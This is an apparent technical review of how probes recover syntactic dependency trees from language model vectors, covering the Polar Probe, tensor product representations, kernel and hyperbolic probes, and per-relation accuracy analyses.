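Subtracting *cat* from *chased* should give a vector that points along the subject prototype, and subtracting *chased* from *cat* should give one that points in the opposite direction. Either result shows that *cat* is the subject and *chased* is its head. If *cat* and *mouse* swap places in the sentence, the directions of the two links change, so the Polar Probe can represent who chased whom.

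### What the Polar Probe recovered

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on the English Web Treebank with vectors from BERT-large and two larger models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured how well directions separate the types with the AUC, the probability that two links of the same type have a higher cosine than two links of different types. An AUC of 50 per cent is chance level.

| Vectors | AUC for relation type (%) |
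|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95 |
| Raw word vectors, no probe | 80 |
| Structural probe trained on distances | 74 |
| Polar Probe on an untrained model | 50 |

The untrained model shows that the Polar Probe cannot create these directions from arbitrary vectors. The raw vectors score well above chance, probably because words of the same class lie near one another, as Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest. The raw vectors also score higher than the distance probe, so a map trained only on distances loses some of the information about types. This fits the PCA check on Multilingual BERT, where the clusters did not depend on the distance probe.

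LAS peaked at layer 16 in all three models, at 70.2 per cent for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B. In Llama-2-7B, the Polar Probe's LAS was around 90 per cent higher than the structural probe's across layers. Diego-Simón and colleagues consider the Polar Probe about as good as DepProbe, but the two figures are not directly comparable because DepProbe's average of 60 covers 13 languages and includes punctuation. The Polar Probe's UUAS was about the same as the structural probe's, so adding directions neither helped nor harmed the recovery of links overall. The best rank for Llama-2-7B was 128, compared with the 4,096 dimensions of its vectors.

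Another test used 100 artificial sentences at three levels of nesting. The shortest had the form "The book fascinates my teacher", the next had a relative clause ("that the boy reads") after *book*, and the longest also had a phrase inside that clause ("besides the car"). In a two-dimensional projection, the words of the main clause kept almost the same arrangement at all three levels, and the probe identified relation types reliably inside and outside the main clause.

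This evidence is weaker than it looks for models that process text from left to right, such as Llama-2 and Mistral, because *the book* comes before the inserted clause and so has identical vectors in all three versions. In these models, only the words after the insertion test whether the arrangement holds under nesting. The sentences also share a template. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of controlled sentences, found that the Polar Probe still lost accuracy on long and deeply nested links, though its accuracy fell more slowly with word distance than the structural probe's.

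### A conflict between distance and type

The Polar Probe cannot represent both tree distances and relation types exactly in a sentence that uses the same relation type twice. Exact tree distances require all the links in the sentence to be perpendicular, but the type code requires links of the same type to be parallel.

In "the big red car", *big* and *red* are both adjectival modifiers of *car*. An ideal type code with links of length 1 puts both one unit from *car* in the same direction, so they share the same point. Their squared distance is 0, although their tree distance is 2. The minimum spanning tree would link *big* to *red* and only one of them to *car*, so it would miss one of the phrase's three links. With k such adjectives, it would miss k − 1 links.

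Repeating a type along a chain has the opposite effect. In "the colour of the door of the house", Universal Dependencies attaches *door* to *colour* and *house* to *door* with the same type of link. The two parallel steps form a straight line of length 2, so the squared distance between *colour* and *house* is 4 instead of 2.

More generally, suppose that every type has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. For each type, two words each have a count of the links of that type between them and the root. The squared distance between the words is the sum, over all types, of the squared difference between their counts. This squared distance equals the tree distance whenever no type occurs twice on the path between the words, as is true for every pair in "The cat quickly chased the mouse" except the two articles.

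The limitation also applies beyond syntax. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) extended the method to relations such as kinship in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, and noted that a polar code in flat space cannot represent some of these relations exactly. For three sisters, the same step would have to lead from the first to the second, from the second to the third and from the first to the third, which is possible only if its length is zero. The researchers therefore left the sibling relation out of the directional part of their loss. The order of relations can also be lost, because adding a "mother" step and a "father" step gives the same point in either order. A person's mother's father and father's mother would then coincide.

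### How both codes can nearly fit

A compromise can avoid most of the damage. Each link can point partly in the direction of its type and partly in a direction of its own, perpendicular to every other direction used in the sentence. If c is the share of a link's squared length that lies in its type's direction, the cosine between two links is c when they have the same type and 0 when they don't. The squared distance between *big* and *red* is then 1 + 1 − 2c = 2(1 − c).

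With c = 0.25, for example, the two adjectives have a squared distance of 1.5, so both are still closer to *car* than to each other. Averaging over many sentences largely cancels out the individual parts of the links, so the prototype points in the type's direction. Each link then has a cosine of 0.5 with its own prototype and 0 with the others. The probe would recover every link, type and head correctly, even though the distances and angles are not exact.

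The same is true of any c above 0 and below 0.5. Linked words have a squared distance of exactly 1, while words m links apart have a squared distance of at least (1 − c)m, which is more than 1 when m is 2 or more. The conflict therefore rules out an exact solution to both tasks, but not perfect scores. Perfect scores are possible with one direction per type and one per link, so 128 dimensions are enough for all the types in Universal Dependencies and a sentence of about 90 words.

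Training must balance the two aims. In this simplified model, perfectly parallel links are never the best solution if types repeat within sentences. As the links start to move apart, the angular loss barely increases because it is squared, while the error in the distance between *big* and *red* falls linearly. How far the links move apart depends on the weight given to the angular loss and on how often types repeat. A real probe is also limited by the directions available in the language model's vectors.

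The two probes have similar UUAS, which suggests that the balance reduces accuracy little on average, but accuracy could still be lower on repeated modifiers if it is higher elsewhere. A direct test would compare the cosines of same-type links within a sentence with those of same-type links from different sentences, and would score repeated modifiers separately.

### Binding words to roles

Besides using the direction between two word vectors, a model could represent a relation by combining each word with its grammatical role and storing all the combinations in one vector. Paul Smolensky developed this idea around 1990 and called it tensor product representations. A word, called the filler, has a vector f, and a role such as "subject" has a vector r. Binding them means multiplying every number in f by every number in r, which gives a table of products. The representation of the sentence is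 the sum of these tables.

For a small example, let *actor* be (1, 0) and *chef* be (0, 1), and let the subject and object roles be (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each row of the table stands for a number in the filler and each column for a number in the role, the two possible sentences about these people give different tables:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
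| The chef will see the actor | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

(The verb is left out to keep the tables small.) The first column contains the subject, which is *actor* in the first sentence and *chef* in the second. Adding the two word vectors instead would give (1, 1) for both sentences. In general, we can "unbind" a role, or recover the word that fills it, by multiplying the table by a vector whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. Such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Unbinding is linear, so if a model represents sentences this way, a linear probe can recover the words in each role.

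Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this account on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They represented each sentence by a single vector, either the output of an embedding model (a model built to represent whole texts as vectors) or the final-layer vector of the full stop in an ordinary language model. They trained an encoder to approximate these vectors as tensor product representations followed by a linear map. The approximation explained 90 to 94 per cent of the variance in the embedding models and 64 to 74 per cent in the language models.

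The encoder's filler vectors, role vectors and linear map determine what a probe for each role should be. Zhang and McCoy calculated it by approximately inverting the linear map, unbinding the role and comparing the result with the vector of each possible word. They compared these constructed probes with linear classifiers trained in the usual way. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the trained probe and then that of the constructed one, in per cent:

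| Model | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.3 / 89.6 | 100 / 98.0 | 96.5 / 91.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 99.8 / 100 | 100 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 99.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9 / 99.7 | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 98.3 |

Guessing would be right about 1 per cent of the time for subjects and objects and 20 per cent for verbs. The constructed probes still depend on annotation, because the encoder received the subject, verb and object of each training sentence. Separately trained subject and object classifiers could use unrelated information, but the constructed probes for *actor* as subject and as object share one vector for the word and differ only in the role they unbind. Their success suggests that the models represent an actor who sees and an actor who is seen partly in the same way.

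However, the fixed template makes it impossible to tell whether the roles are grammatical. The subject is always the second word and the object always the sixth, so "subject" could equally mean "first noun". Separating the two would require a test with varied word order.

Full dependency trees also need more than a short list of roles. If both adjectives in "the big car hit the red van" were bound to a single "modifier" role, unbinding it would return the sum of *big* and *red*, without indicating which adjective belongs to which noun. The roles would have to include a position in the tree, such as "modifier of the subject". Zhang and McCoy leave syntax trees to future work.

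## Choosing between a linear map and other geometries

The links that a structural probe misses may still be present in the word vectors, in a form that no linear map can recover. Several researchers have looked for such links by measuring distance differently, and their scores usually rose. But changing the distance also changes which linear map training selects, and in the best-known experiment the whole gain must come from that change.

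### Probing with kernels

Hewitt and Manning's probe learns a distance function from examples of how far apart words should be. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, recognised this as metric learning, an established branch of machine learning, and borrowed its standard method for making a distance non-linear. The method uses a kernel, a function κ(x, y) that measures how similar two vectors are. If the kernel meets a mathematical condition (it must be positive semi-definite), its value equals the dot product of two other vectors, φ(x) and φ(y), in a space that may have many more dimensions. The distance in that space follows from the kernel alone:

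‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y)

A probe can therefore measure distances after a complicated transformation φ without computing φ, which is called the kernel trick. If the kernel is the dot product, φ leaves the vectors unchanged and the formula gives the ordinary squared distance.

White and colleagues applied their kernels to the mapped vectors Bhᵢ, so their non-linear probes have exactly as many trainable values as the linear one. They wanted to avoid comparing a small linear probe with a large neural network, which might learn to parse by itself. They tried three kernels. The polynomial kernel adds a constant to the dot product and raises the result to a power, and the sigmoid kernel passes the dot product through an S-shaped curve. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

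κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) = exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ determines how quickly it falls.

They trained the probes on the last layer of multilingual BERT, with up to 12,000 sentences from Universal Dependencies in each of six languages:

| Language | UUAS, linear (%) | UUAS, RBF (%) | Distance correlation, linear | Distance correlation, RBF |
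|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 60.99 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 57.96 | 62.77 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 63.08 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 71.87 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 56.96 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 61.67 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF kernel raised UUAS in all six languages, and each gain was statistically significant. The distance correlation rose in three languages and fell in the other three. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly.

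### Why the RBF kernel cannot change the tree

A short calculation shows that this conclusion does not follow. Write s for the ordinary squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖². Putting the RBF kernel into the formula for distances gives a squared distance of

2 − 2 exp(−s / 2σ²)

which depends only on s and rises whenever s rises. With σ² = 1, ordinary squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The RBF kernel compresses long distances, but it never changes which of two pairs of words is closer.

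UUAS and the distance correlation depend only on that order, so for any given matrix B, the RBF probe and the linear probe produce the same spanning tree and get the same scores. A linear map can therefore match every RBF score in the table. For example, measuring ordinary squared distances with the matrix from the trained English RBF probe would recover the same 62.77 per cent of the links. The linear probe scored lower because its training produced a worse matrix.

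The shape of the RBF distance suggests why training with it found better ones. The RBF distance can never exceed √2, or about 1.41. For two words that are two or more links apart, the gap that training tries to minimise is therefore always the tree distance minus the RBF distance, and training can reduce it only by moving the words farther apart. Whether the tree distance is 2 or 12 makes no difference, because the larger number only adds a constant to the loss. So an RBF probe learns only which words are linked in the training trees, which is all that a spanning tree requires. White and colleagues pointed out that the RBF distance has an upper limit and that pairs of distant words have little influence on its training, and they suggested this as a reason for its weaker distance correlations.

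The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage. White and colleagues' formula for it uses plain distance, which fits trees less well than squared distance. Hall Maudslay and colleagues, whose experimental design they followed, give the same formula but say in a footnote that they squared the distance in practice, so White and colleagues may have done the same. Regularisation may also have contributed to the RBF kernel's gains. White and colleagues attribute them to the kernel combined with penalties that keep the entries of BᵀB small or its rank low, but they don't report scores for a linear probe with the same penalties.

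The polynomial and sigmoid kernels can change the order of the pairs, because their distances also depend on the lengths of the mapped vectors. This makes them a better test for non-linear structure, but they mostly did worse than the linear probe. The sigmoid kernel lowered UUAS in every language. The polynomial kernel lowered it in four of the six languages but raised it in English and Tamil, where it also gave the best distance correlation of any probe. The results in those two languages are the experiment's best hint of another geometry.

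White and colleagues attributed the RBF kernel's success to its resemblance to attention. BERT's attention weights depend on the exponential of a dot product between two transformed word vectors, and the RBF kernel is proportional to such an exponential if all mapped vectors have length 1. But BERT transforms the two words with different matrices, and nothing keeps the lengths at 1. Even an exact resemblance would not be a reason to prefer the RBF distance to the ordinary one, because a larger dot product between vectors of length 1 always means a smaller ordinary distance.

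Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, found the description of the distance unclear and could not reproduce the results. Their own version applies a non-linear function to each mapped vector separately, then takes the ordinary distance between the results. On the English Web Treebank, their RBF probe raised UUAS from 66.65 to 69.71 per cent on the last layer of BERT and from 60.10 to 60.77 on the last layer of BERT-large. The spanning-tree argument does not cover this probe, because a function applied to each word separately can change the order of the distances. Pal and Pawar do not report how much the scores vary between training runs, and the 0.67-point gain on BERT-large could easily be noise. Their printed RBF formula also turns each word into a single number, which would put all the words on a line and make every predicted tree a chain. The code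 presumably does something else, so it is hard to say which geometry they tested.

### Changing only the loss

If the RBF kernel's gain comes from training, changing the loss should be able to produce a similar gain without a kernel. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had done this a year earlier with a parser-style loss, using the same language model, layer and treebanks. Their loss added 11.1 points of UUAS in English, more than twice the 4.8 points that the RBF kernel added.

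The same loss had lowered the distance correlation. In a further test, Hall Maudslay and colleagues took each probe's predicted tree, counted the links between every two words in it, and correlated these counts with the true tree distances. The gap between the two losses almost disappeared, with an average difference of 0.0006 in favour of the parser-style loss. In Arabic and Japanese, where that loss had done especially badly, the scores recovered almost completely. Most of the drop therefore came from the probe's distances between unlinked words, which the loss never required to reflect the number of links separating them, rather than from worse trees.

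One of their reviewers objected that a probe trained to produce trees can no longer show whether the trees were there "organically". They replied that Hewitt and Manning's probe learns from the same trees, converted into tables of distances. This is a fair reply about the training data, but the two losses still test different hypotheses, since Hewitt and Manning's concerns the distances between all words and theirs concerns only which words are linked.

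### Probing in hyperbolic space

Hyperbolic space is a curved space in which the volume within a given distance of any point grows exponentially with that distance, whereas in flat space with a fixed number of dimensions it grows only as a power of the distance. The number of nodes in a fully branching tree also grows exponentially with depth, so a large tree becomes crowded in a flat space of few dimensions but not in a hyperbolic one.

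A head with six dependents spaced evenly around it on a plane illustrates the difference. If the plane is flat and each link has length 1, neighbouring dependents are also 1 apart, as close to each other as to their head. On a hyperbolic plane with a curvature of −1, they are 1.12 apart. If the links are 5 units long, neighbouring dependents on the hyperbolic plane are 8.6 apart, close to the length of the 10-unit path through the head.

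With enough dimensions, this advantage is unnecessary, since squared distances in flat space can represent any tree exactly if there is one dimension per link. The question is whether hyperbolic distance fits BERT's vectors better in practice. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, tested this with a linear map of rank 64 followed by a fixed step that moves the mapped vectors into the Poincaré ball. This is a model of hyperbolic space in which every point lies inside a ball and distances grow without limit towards its surface. They then fitted squared hyperbolic distances to tree distances with Hewitt and Manning's loss, on the same *Wall Street Journal* sentences:

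| Vectors | UUAS, flat / hyperbolic (%) | Distance correlation, flat / hyperbolic | Root found, flat / hyperbolic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 0 (no context) | 26.8 / 25.8 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 54.3 / 53.5 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 / 79.8 | 0.83 / 0.87 | 86.5 / 88.4 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 / 83.7 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 88.0 / 91.3 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 / 85.1 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 89.4 / 91.1 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 / 85.9 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 90.1 / 91.7 |

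The hyperbolic probe scored higher than the flat probe on both UUAS and distance correlation for every set of contextual vectors. Its scores for context-free vectors did not rise, which suggests that the probe had not learned to parse by itself. When Chen and colleagues added a small recurrent network to the hyperbolic probe and trained it on distance and depth together, its UUAS on the context-free vectors rose from 19.3 to 74.1 per cent. The hyperbolic probe had its largest advantage on long sentences, on types of relation that tend to join distant words, and at low ranks, where crowding should matter most. As Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature towards zero, its scores approached those of the flat probe.

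The spanning-tree argument does not apply here, because hyperbolic distance can rank pairs of points differently from flat distance. Mapping vectors into the Poincaré ball keeps their directions and, apart from a constant factor of 2, their distances from the origin, but it spreads out points that are far from the origin. If we ignore that factor, two points on opposite sides of the origin, each half a unit from it, are 1 apart in both geometries. Two points that are each 2 units from the origin and 1 apart in flat space are 1.63 apart in hyperbolic space.

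The depth scores give an idea of how much the training set-up may have contributed. Depth depends only on the distance from the origin, and mapping into the ball doubles that distance. By this calculation, the hyperbolic depth probe is an ordinary depth probe with its matrix multiplied by two, so its geometry cannot improve its scores. Yet it found the root in 91.3 per cent of sentences with BERT-base, against 88.0 for the flat probe. The flat scores in the table are identical to those Hewitt and Manning published in 2019, so the gap probably comes from differences in rank, training schedule or the choice of final model. Such differences could also explain part of the 2.6 to 4.2 point gain in UUAS.

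Chen and colleagues trained flat and hyperbolic probes in which one map had to fit both distance and depth. For BERT-base, fitting both lowered UUAS by 6.0 points to 73.8 per cent in flat space, and by 5.5 points to 78.2 per cent in hyperbolic space. They did not compare the hyperbolic probe with a linear map trained on the parser-style loss, so a better loss in flat space might still close the gap. They call their work exploratory and say they cannot conclude that BERT's syntactic space is hyperbolic.

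### Known cases of non-linear features

Neural networks store some information in forms that a single direction or a linear map cannot capture. Two of the clearest examples do not involve syntax trees, but they show what such forms can look like and which probes would find them.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles in calculations that wrap around, such as counting forward from a given day. No single direction can represent such a circle, because a line running from Monday to Sunday would put those two days farthest apart even though they are adjacent in the weekly cycle.

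An earlier version of the paper prompted a discussion about whether such a feature should count as non-linear. Engels and colleagues now call the circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. A structural probe could recover the order of the distances on such a circle with a linear map of rank 2. For example, if seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the squared distances between days one, two and three steps apart are 0.75, 2.45 and 3.80, so they increase with the number of steps.

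Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe an encoding that a linear map does miss. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a single vector as their memory, to repeat random sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in that vector, gave each symbol the same direction wherever it occurred and used its magnitude to mark its position. In a process that Csordás and colleagues compare to peeling an onion, the network outputs the symbol with the largest magnitude, then removes it from memory so that the next symbol becomes the largest.

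To test this account, Csordás and colleagues tried to swap one symbol in the memory for another and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. In networks of size 64, swapping the linear subspace for a position never worked, but adding a suitably scaled difference between the two symbols' vectors worked 87 per cent of the time. In networks of size 1,024, swapping subspaces worked every time, so a network with enough room stored the positions linearly. They suspect that transformers could also develop onion-like codes, but they did not test any transformers.

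They also tried to decode the small networks' memories with probes. A linear probe failed, and so did a small neural network that read out all the positions at once. Only probes that removed the symbols one at a time succeeded. One of these, which Csordás and colleagues designed for this code, was 98 per cent accurate. A general non-linear probe can therefore miss a non-linear code that a probe of the right form reads almost perfectly.

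*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which a network's state is a sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, in which the next layer can recover each feature with a linear function. The onion code is close to a sum of scaled symbol vectors, but no linear function can recover the symbol at a given position. A structural probe could not recover syntax stored in a similar code, but nobody has shown that language models store syntax this way.

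### Choosing a distance and a loss

A linear map with squared Euclidean distance is still the usual starting point for dependency trees, and Diego-Simón and colleagues used it in their 2025 study of large language models. Before claiming that another distance finds more syntax, a researcher should check whether it can rank word pairs in a different order. The simplest way is to keep the trained matrix, replace the new distance with the ordinary squared one, and rebuild the trees. If the trees stay the same, the new distance has only changed how the probe was trained, and a linear map with the ordinary distance achieves the same higher score.

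The training loss should match the claim being tested. The parser-style loss trains directly on links, so it suits the question of how many links a linear map can recover. However, a map that sends every vector to zero makes all trees equally short and has a loss of zero, so training can reduce the loss just by shrinking the map. Requiring the true tree to be shorter than its competitors by a fixed margin prevents the zero map from having zero loss. Claims about the distances between all words should instead be tested with Hewitt and Manning's loss and the distance correlation.

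The distance must also be able to fit the structure. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find routes through small binary trees described in the prompt, then fitted plain distances between the vectors of the visited nodes to the tree distances. A route with two legs can branch, and plain distances cannot fit a branching tree exactly, so some error would remain even with ideal vectors. Before fitting the map, they also reduced the vectors to the ten directions of greatest variation. The correlation with tree distance rose substantially when they kept 50 directions, so this common simplification had removed some of the information about the tree.

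A distance that ranks pairs differently from the flat distance needs a fair comparison with it. The researcher should give both probes the same loss, rank, regularisation and tuning, and train each several times. Repeating the comparison with a second loss makes it much harder to attribute a gain to training, and repeating it at several ranks shows whether the new geometry only reduces the number of dimensions the probe needs. The comparison should also include context-free vectors, because if the new probe scores higher on those too, it may be doing some of the parsing itself.

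If the flat probe still falls short, a more informative next step is to write down a specific alternative, as Csordás and colleagues did for the onion code, and build a probe that can read little else. A larger neural network is a poor choice because it may learn to parse and may still miss an unusual code.

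## Finding which relations and constructions the probe misses

UUAS gives every link the same weight, so it mostly reflects the common types of relation. Vigneaux and colleagues count 33,686 links of 42 types in the development section of the Penn Treebank. Five types make up half of the links: prepositions, objects of prepositions, determiners, nouns that modify other nouns, and subjects. Adverbial clauses, such as "because it rained" in "we left because it rained", account for 293 links, or 0.9 per cent. Finding all of these instead of none would raise a probe's UUAS by less than one point. Researchers can learn which links a probe misses by sorting the links in ordinary text into groups, or by writing sentences that differ in only one respect.

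### Longer and deeper links

In their 2025 study, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural probes and Polar Probes on layer 16 of the three models from their 2024 study, using the same treebank. They checked whether the predicted spanning tree contained each true link. On the treebank's own sentences, accuracy fell as the two words stood farther apart and as the head lay deeper in the tree. For heads at depth 10, the trained probes no longer did much better than distances between the raw word vectors.

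A head at depth 10 can only occur in a sentence of at least 12 words, and longer sentences have more word pairs that could be included in the spanning tree. Sentence length may therefore explain some of the effect of depth. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the probe's successes from word distance, depth and word predictability, and it relied most on distance and depth. Their main analysis did not include sentence length.

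They also generated 80,000 sentences from a small vocabulary, using three constructions with one to three levels of nesting. These sentences follow the same patterns, with two levels:

| Construction | Example | Effect of more nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The boy near the girl behind the guard sings | More nouns separate the subject from the verb |
| Centre embedding | The boy that the girl that the guard knows likes sings | The outer subjects move away from their verbs |
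| Right branching | The boy thinks that the girl hopes that the guard sings | Depth grows, but each subject stays next to its verb |

The test sentences varied word distance without adding nouns by placing adverbs before the verb, as in "The boy quickly and quietly sings". A word distance of three was enough to lower accuracy on the link between subject and verb by about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Strings of adverbs in this position are unusual in English, so unfamiliar wording may account for part of the drop.

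In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are always adjacent, yet the probes found their link less often when it was more deeply nested. The raw vectors did equally well on this link, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to the two words being neighbours. Within a single sentence, however, the probes did better on the inner pairs than on the outer ones, because the shorter distance between the inner words outweighed their greater depth.

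In right-branching sentences, which keep the distance constant, accuracy fell with depth at first but recovered in the last clause, the deepest. Diego-Simón and colleagues compare this with human memory for lists, where the first and last items are easiest to recall. A link's position in the sentence seems to matter as well as its depth.

Word predictability had little effect on the probes' accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured predictability by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives a word in its context. In the treebank, accuracy hardly changed with surprisal. In controlled sentences with one prepositional phrase, it rose slightly with the verb's surprisal and fell slightly with the subject's. They conclude that the probes respond more to structural properties than to statistical ones. But word distance, which had the clearest effect, is also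 a surface property, so the result better supports the narrower conclusion that unexpected words don't affect the probes' accuracy much.

### Nouns between the subject and the verb

The Polar Probe got most sentences wrong when a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb. It tended to link the verb both to the subject and to the noun just before the verb, known as an attractor. In "The boy near the girl sings", the true tree links *boy* to both *sings* and *girl*. If the probe links *sings* to both nouns, it cannot also link the nouns to each other, because the three links would form a loop. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probe also had trouble linking the preposition to its noun. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT-large, whose vector for each word also reflects the words after it. In four examples from 2019, Hewitt's probe correctly linked subject and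 verb across several nouns, but these also came from BERT-large, so they may have given too favourable a picture of other models.

People occasionally make related mistakes, called agreement attraction, such as saying "the key to the cabinets are missing" or not noticing the error when they read it. To test how closely the probe's mistakes resemble these, Diego-Simón and colleagues varied whether the nouns were singular or plural. The Polar Probe missed the subject more often when the noun between the subject and the verb had the same number as the subject, as in "the boy near the girl sings", than when its number differed, as in "the boy near the girls sings".

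This would be the opposite of the pattern in speech, where an agreement error can only show up when the two nouns differ in number. It fits some of the evidence on reading better. Franck and Wagers (2020) review that evidence in *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* and note that an attractor of a different number usually has no effect on the reading of grammatical sentences. In the studies that did find an effect, readers were faster or made fewer comprehension errors when the attractor differed in number from the subject than when it matched. One explanation is that readers search memory for a noun with the right features when they reach the verb, and a matching attractor is easier to confuse with the subject.

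The Polar Probe also made more errors when the verb was ungrammatical. Human readers typically show a more specific effect, in which an ungrammatical verb disturbs them less when the attractor agrees with it, as in "the boy near the girls sing". A general rise in errors does not establish the same effect, because a verb that disagrees with its subject may simply have a vector farther from the subject's. A closer comparison would check whether ungrammatical verbs cause more wrong links to attractors that agree with them than to attractors that do not. Diego-Simón and colleagues call the resemblance to human errors superficial, given how often the probe fails on simple sentences.

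### Scores for each type of relation

Vigneaux and colleagues sorted the links in ordinary text by type. Their measure, UASL, is the share of true links of one type that the predicted tree contains. They calculated it for all 42 types in the Penn Treebank, using BERT-base and the four other models from their UUAS comparison. Some of the results for BERT-base are as follows, with the linked words in italics where there are two:

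| Relation | Example | Links scored | Word distance within which 90% of links fall | UASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiword expression | as well as | 51 | 1 | Among the highest |
| Passive auxiliary | it *was sold* | 286 | 2 | Among the highest |
| Expletive | *there is* time | 32 | 4 | Among the highest |
| Adjective | a *red car* | 2,506 | 2 | Upper middle |
| Clausal complement | I *think* she *left* | 553 | 17 | Middle |
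| Relative clause | the *man* who *left* | 290 | 9 | Lower middle |
| Coordination | *cats* and *dogs* | 1,009 | 13 | Lower middle |
| Parataxis | it *failed*: nobody *came* | 56 | 17 | Very low |
| Adverbial clause | we *left* because it *rained* | 293 | 17 | Lower still |

Frequency does not explain this order. Passive auxiliaries, relative clauses and adverbial clauses are almost equally common, but passive auxiliaries rank near the top, relative clauses in the lower middle and adverbial clauses at the bottom.

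The average length of a link after the map does not explain these scores either. Coenen and colleagues found that adverbial clauses were among the shortest links in BERT-large and passive auxiliaries among the longest, the reverse of what one might expect from the scores. A spanning tree depends only on how distances compare, so it can include a long link if the alternatives are longer and omit a short one if another pair of words is closer still.

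Objects scored higher than subjects, and indirect objects higher than direct ones. Vigneaux and colleagues connect this with the linguistic distinction between internal arguments, which combine closely with the verb, and external ones. A simpler explanation is word distance. Nine tenths of direct objects are within four words of their verb, compared with seven words for subjects and 12 for the subjects of passive verbs. Direct objects also score only slightly higher than subjects, and the two scores track each other closely in all five models. The scores for indirect objects are based on only 18 links, so a single link changes them by more than five points.

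### Distance and the variety of heads

In all five models, UASL averaged over relations drops steeply over the first few words of distance and then levels off. In BERT-base, a straight line against the logarithm of word distance fits the typical relation well. The median R², the share of variation the line accounts for, is 0.777 across relations and layers. The fit is nearly perfect for negations, copulas and auxiliaries. Clausal complements span the widest range of distances of any relation, but their UASL barely declines. Adverbial clauses cover similar distances and do far worse, so distance cannot be the only cause.

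Vigneaux and colleagues looked for another cause in the variety of words that can act as the head. The usual measure of variety is entropy, which is low if a few words account for most cases and high if many words share them equally. Ordinary entropy treats *buy* and *purchase* as no more alike than *buy* and *seven*, although a language model gives the first two similar vectors. They therefore used similarity-aware entropy, a measure that ecologists developed for the diversity of species. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) describes its three ingredients: a set of species, the relative abundance of each, and a similarity between every two species from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Here the species are the words that occur as heads of a relation. If p(x) is the share of links whose head is the word x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of the words x and y, the entropy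 is

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

The inner sum measures how typical a word is of the relation's heads, counting similar words as partial matches. Suppose a relation has four equally common heads. If no two are at all similar, the inner sum is 0.25 for each word, and the entropy is 2 bits, the same as ordinary entropy. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the inner sum is 0.25 × (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 0.85, and the entropy is 0.23 bits. Vigneaux and colleagues took the similarities from a separate set of word vectors, which has one vector per word regardless of context.

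They then fitted a formula that predicts a relation's UASL from three quantities. For BERT-base it is

UASL = 1.045 − 0.082 × (head entropy) − 0.252 × (mean log distance) + 0.163 × (spread of log distance)

where the spread is the standard deviation. Two invented relations show how it works, using natural logarithms:

| | Invented relation A | Invented relation B |
|---|---|---|
| Word distances | Half 1, half 2 | Half 4, half 16 |
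| Mean log distance | 0.35 | 2.08 |
| Spread of log distance | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Head entropy (bits) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Predicted UASL | 97% | 47% |

Relation B's greater mean distance lowers its score by 44 points and its more varied heads lower it by 12, while its wider spread of distances raises it by 6. The wider spread helps because, for a given mean, a relation with more varied distances usually has more short links, which are easier to recover.

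The formula has an R² of 0.736 for BERT-base and between 0.61 and 0.75 for the other four models. All three effects have the same sign in every model, though the effect of spread is not statistically significant in ModernBERT. The variety of dependents has no comparable effect. The result for heads hardly changed when Vigneaux and colleagues measured similarity with BERT's own vectors.

The fit weights each relation by its number of links, so the same five relations that dominate UUAS carry half the weight here, while adverbial clauses and parataxis together carry about 1 per cent. A high R² is therefore little evidence of how well the formula explains the relations that the probe recovers worst. The data are also limited to English, and Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point in each model, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

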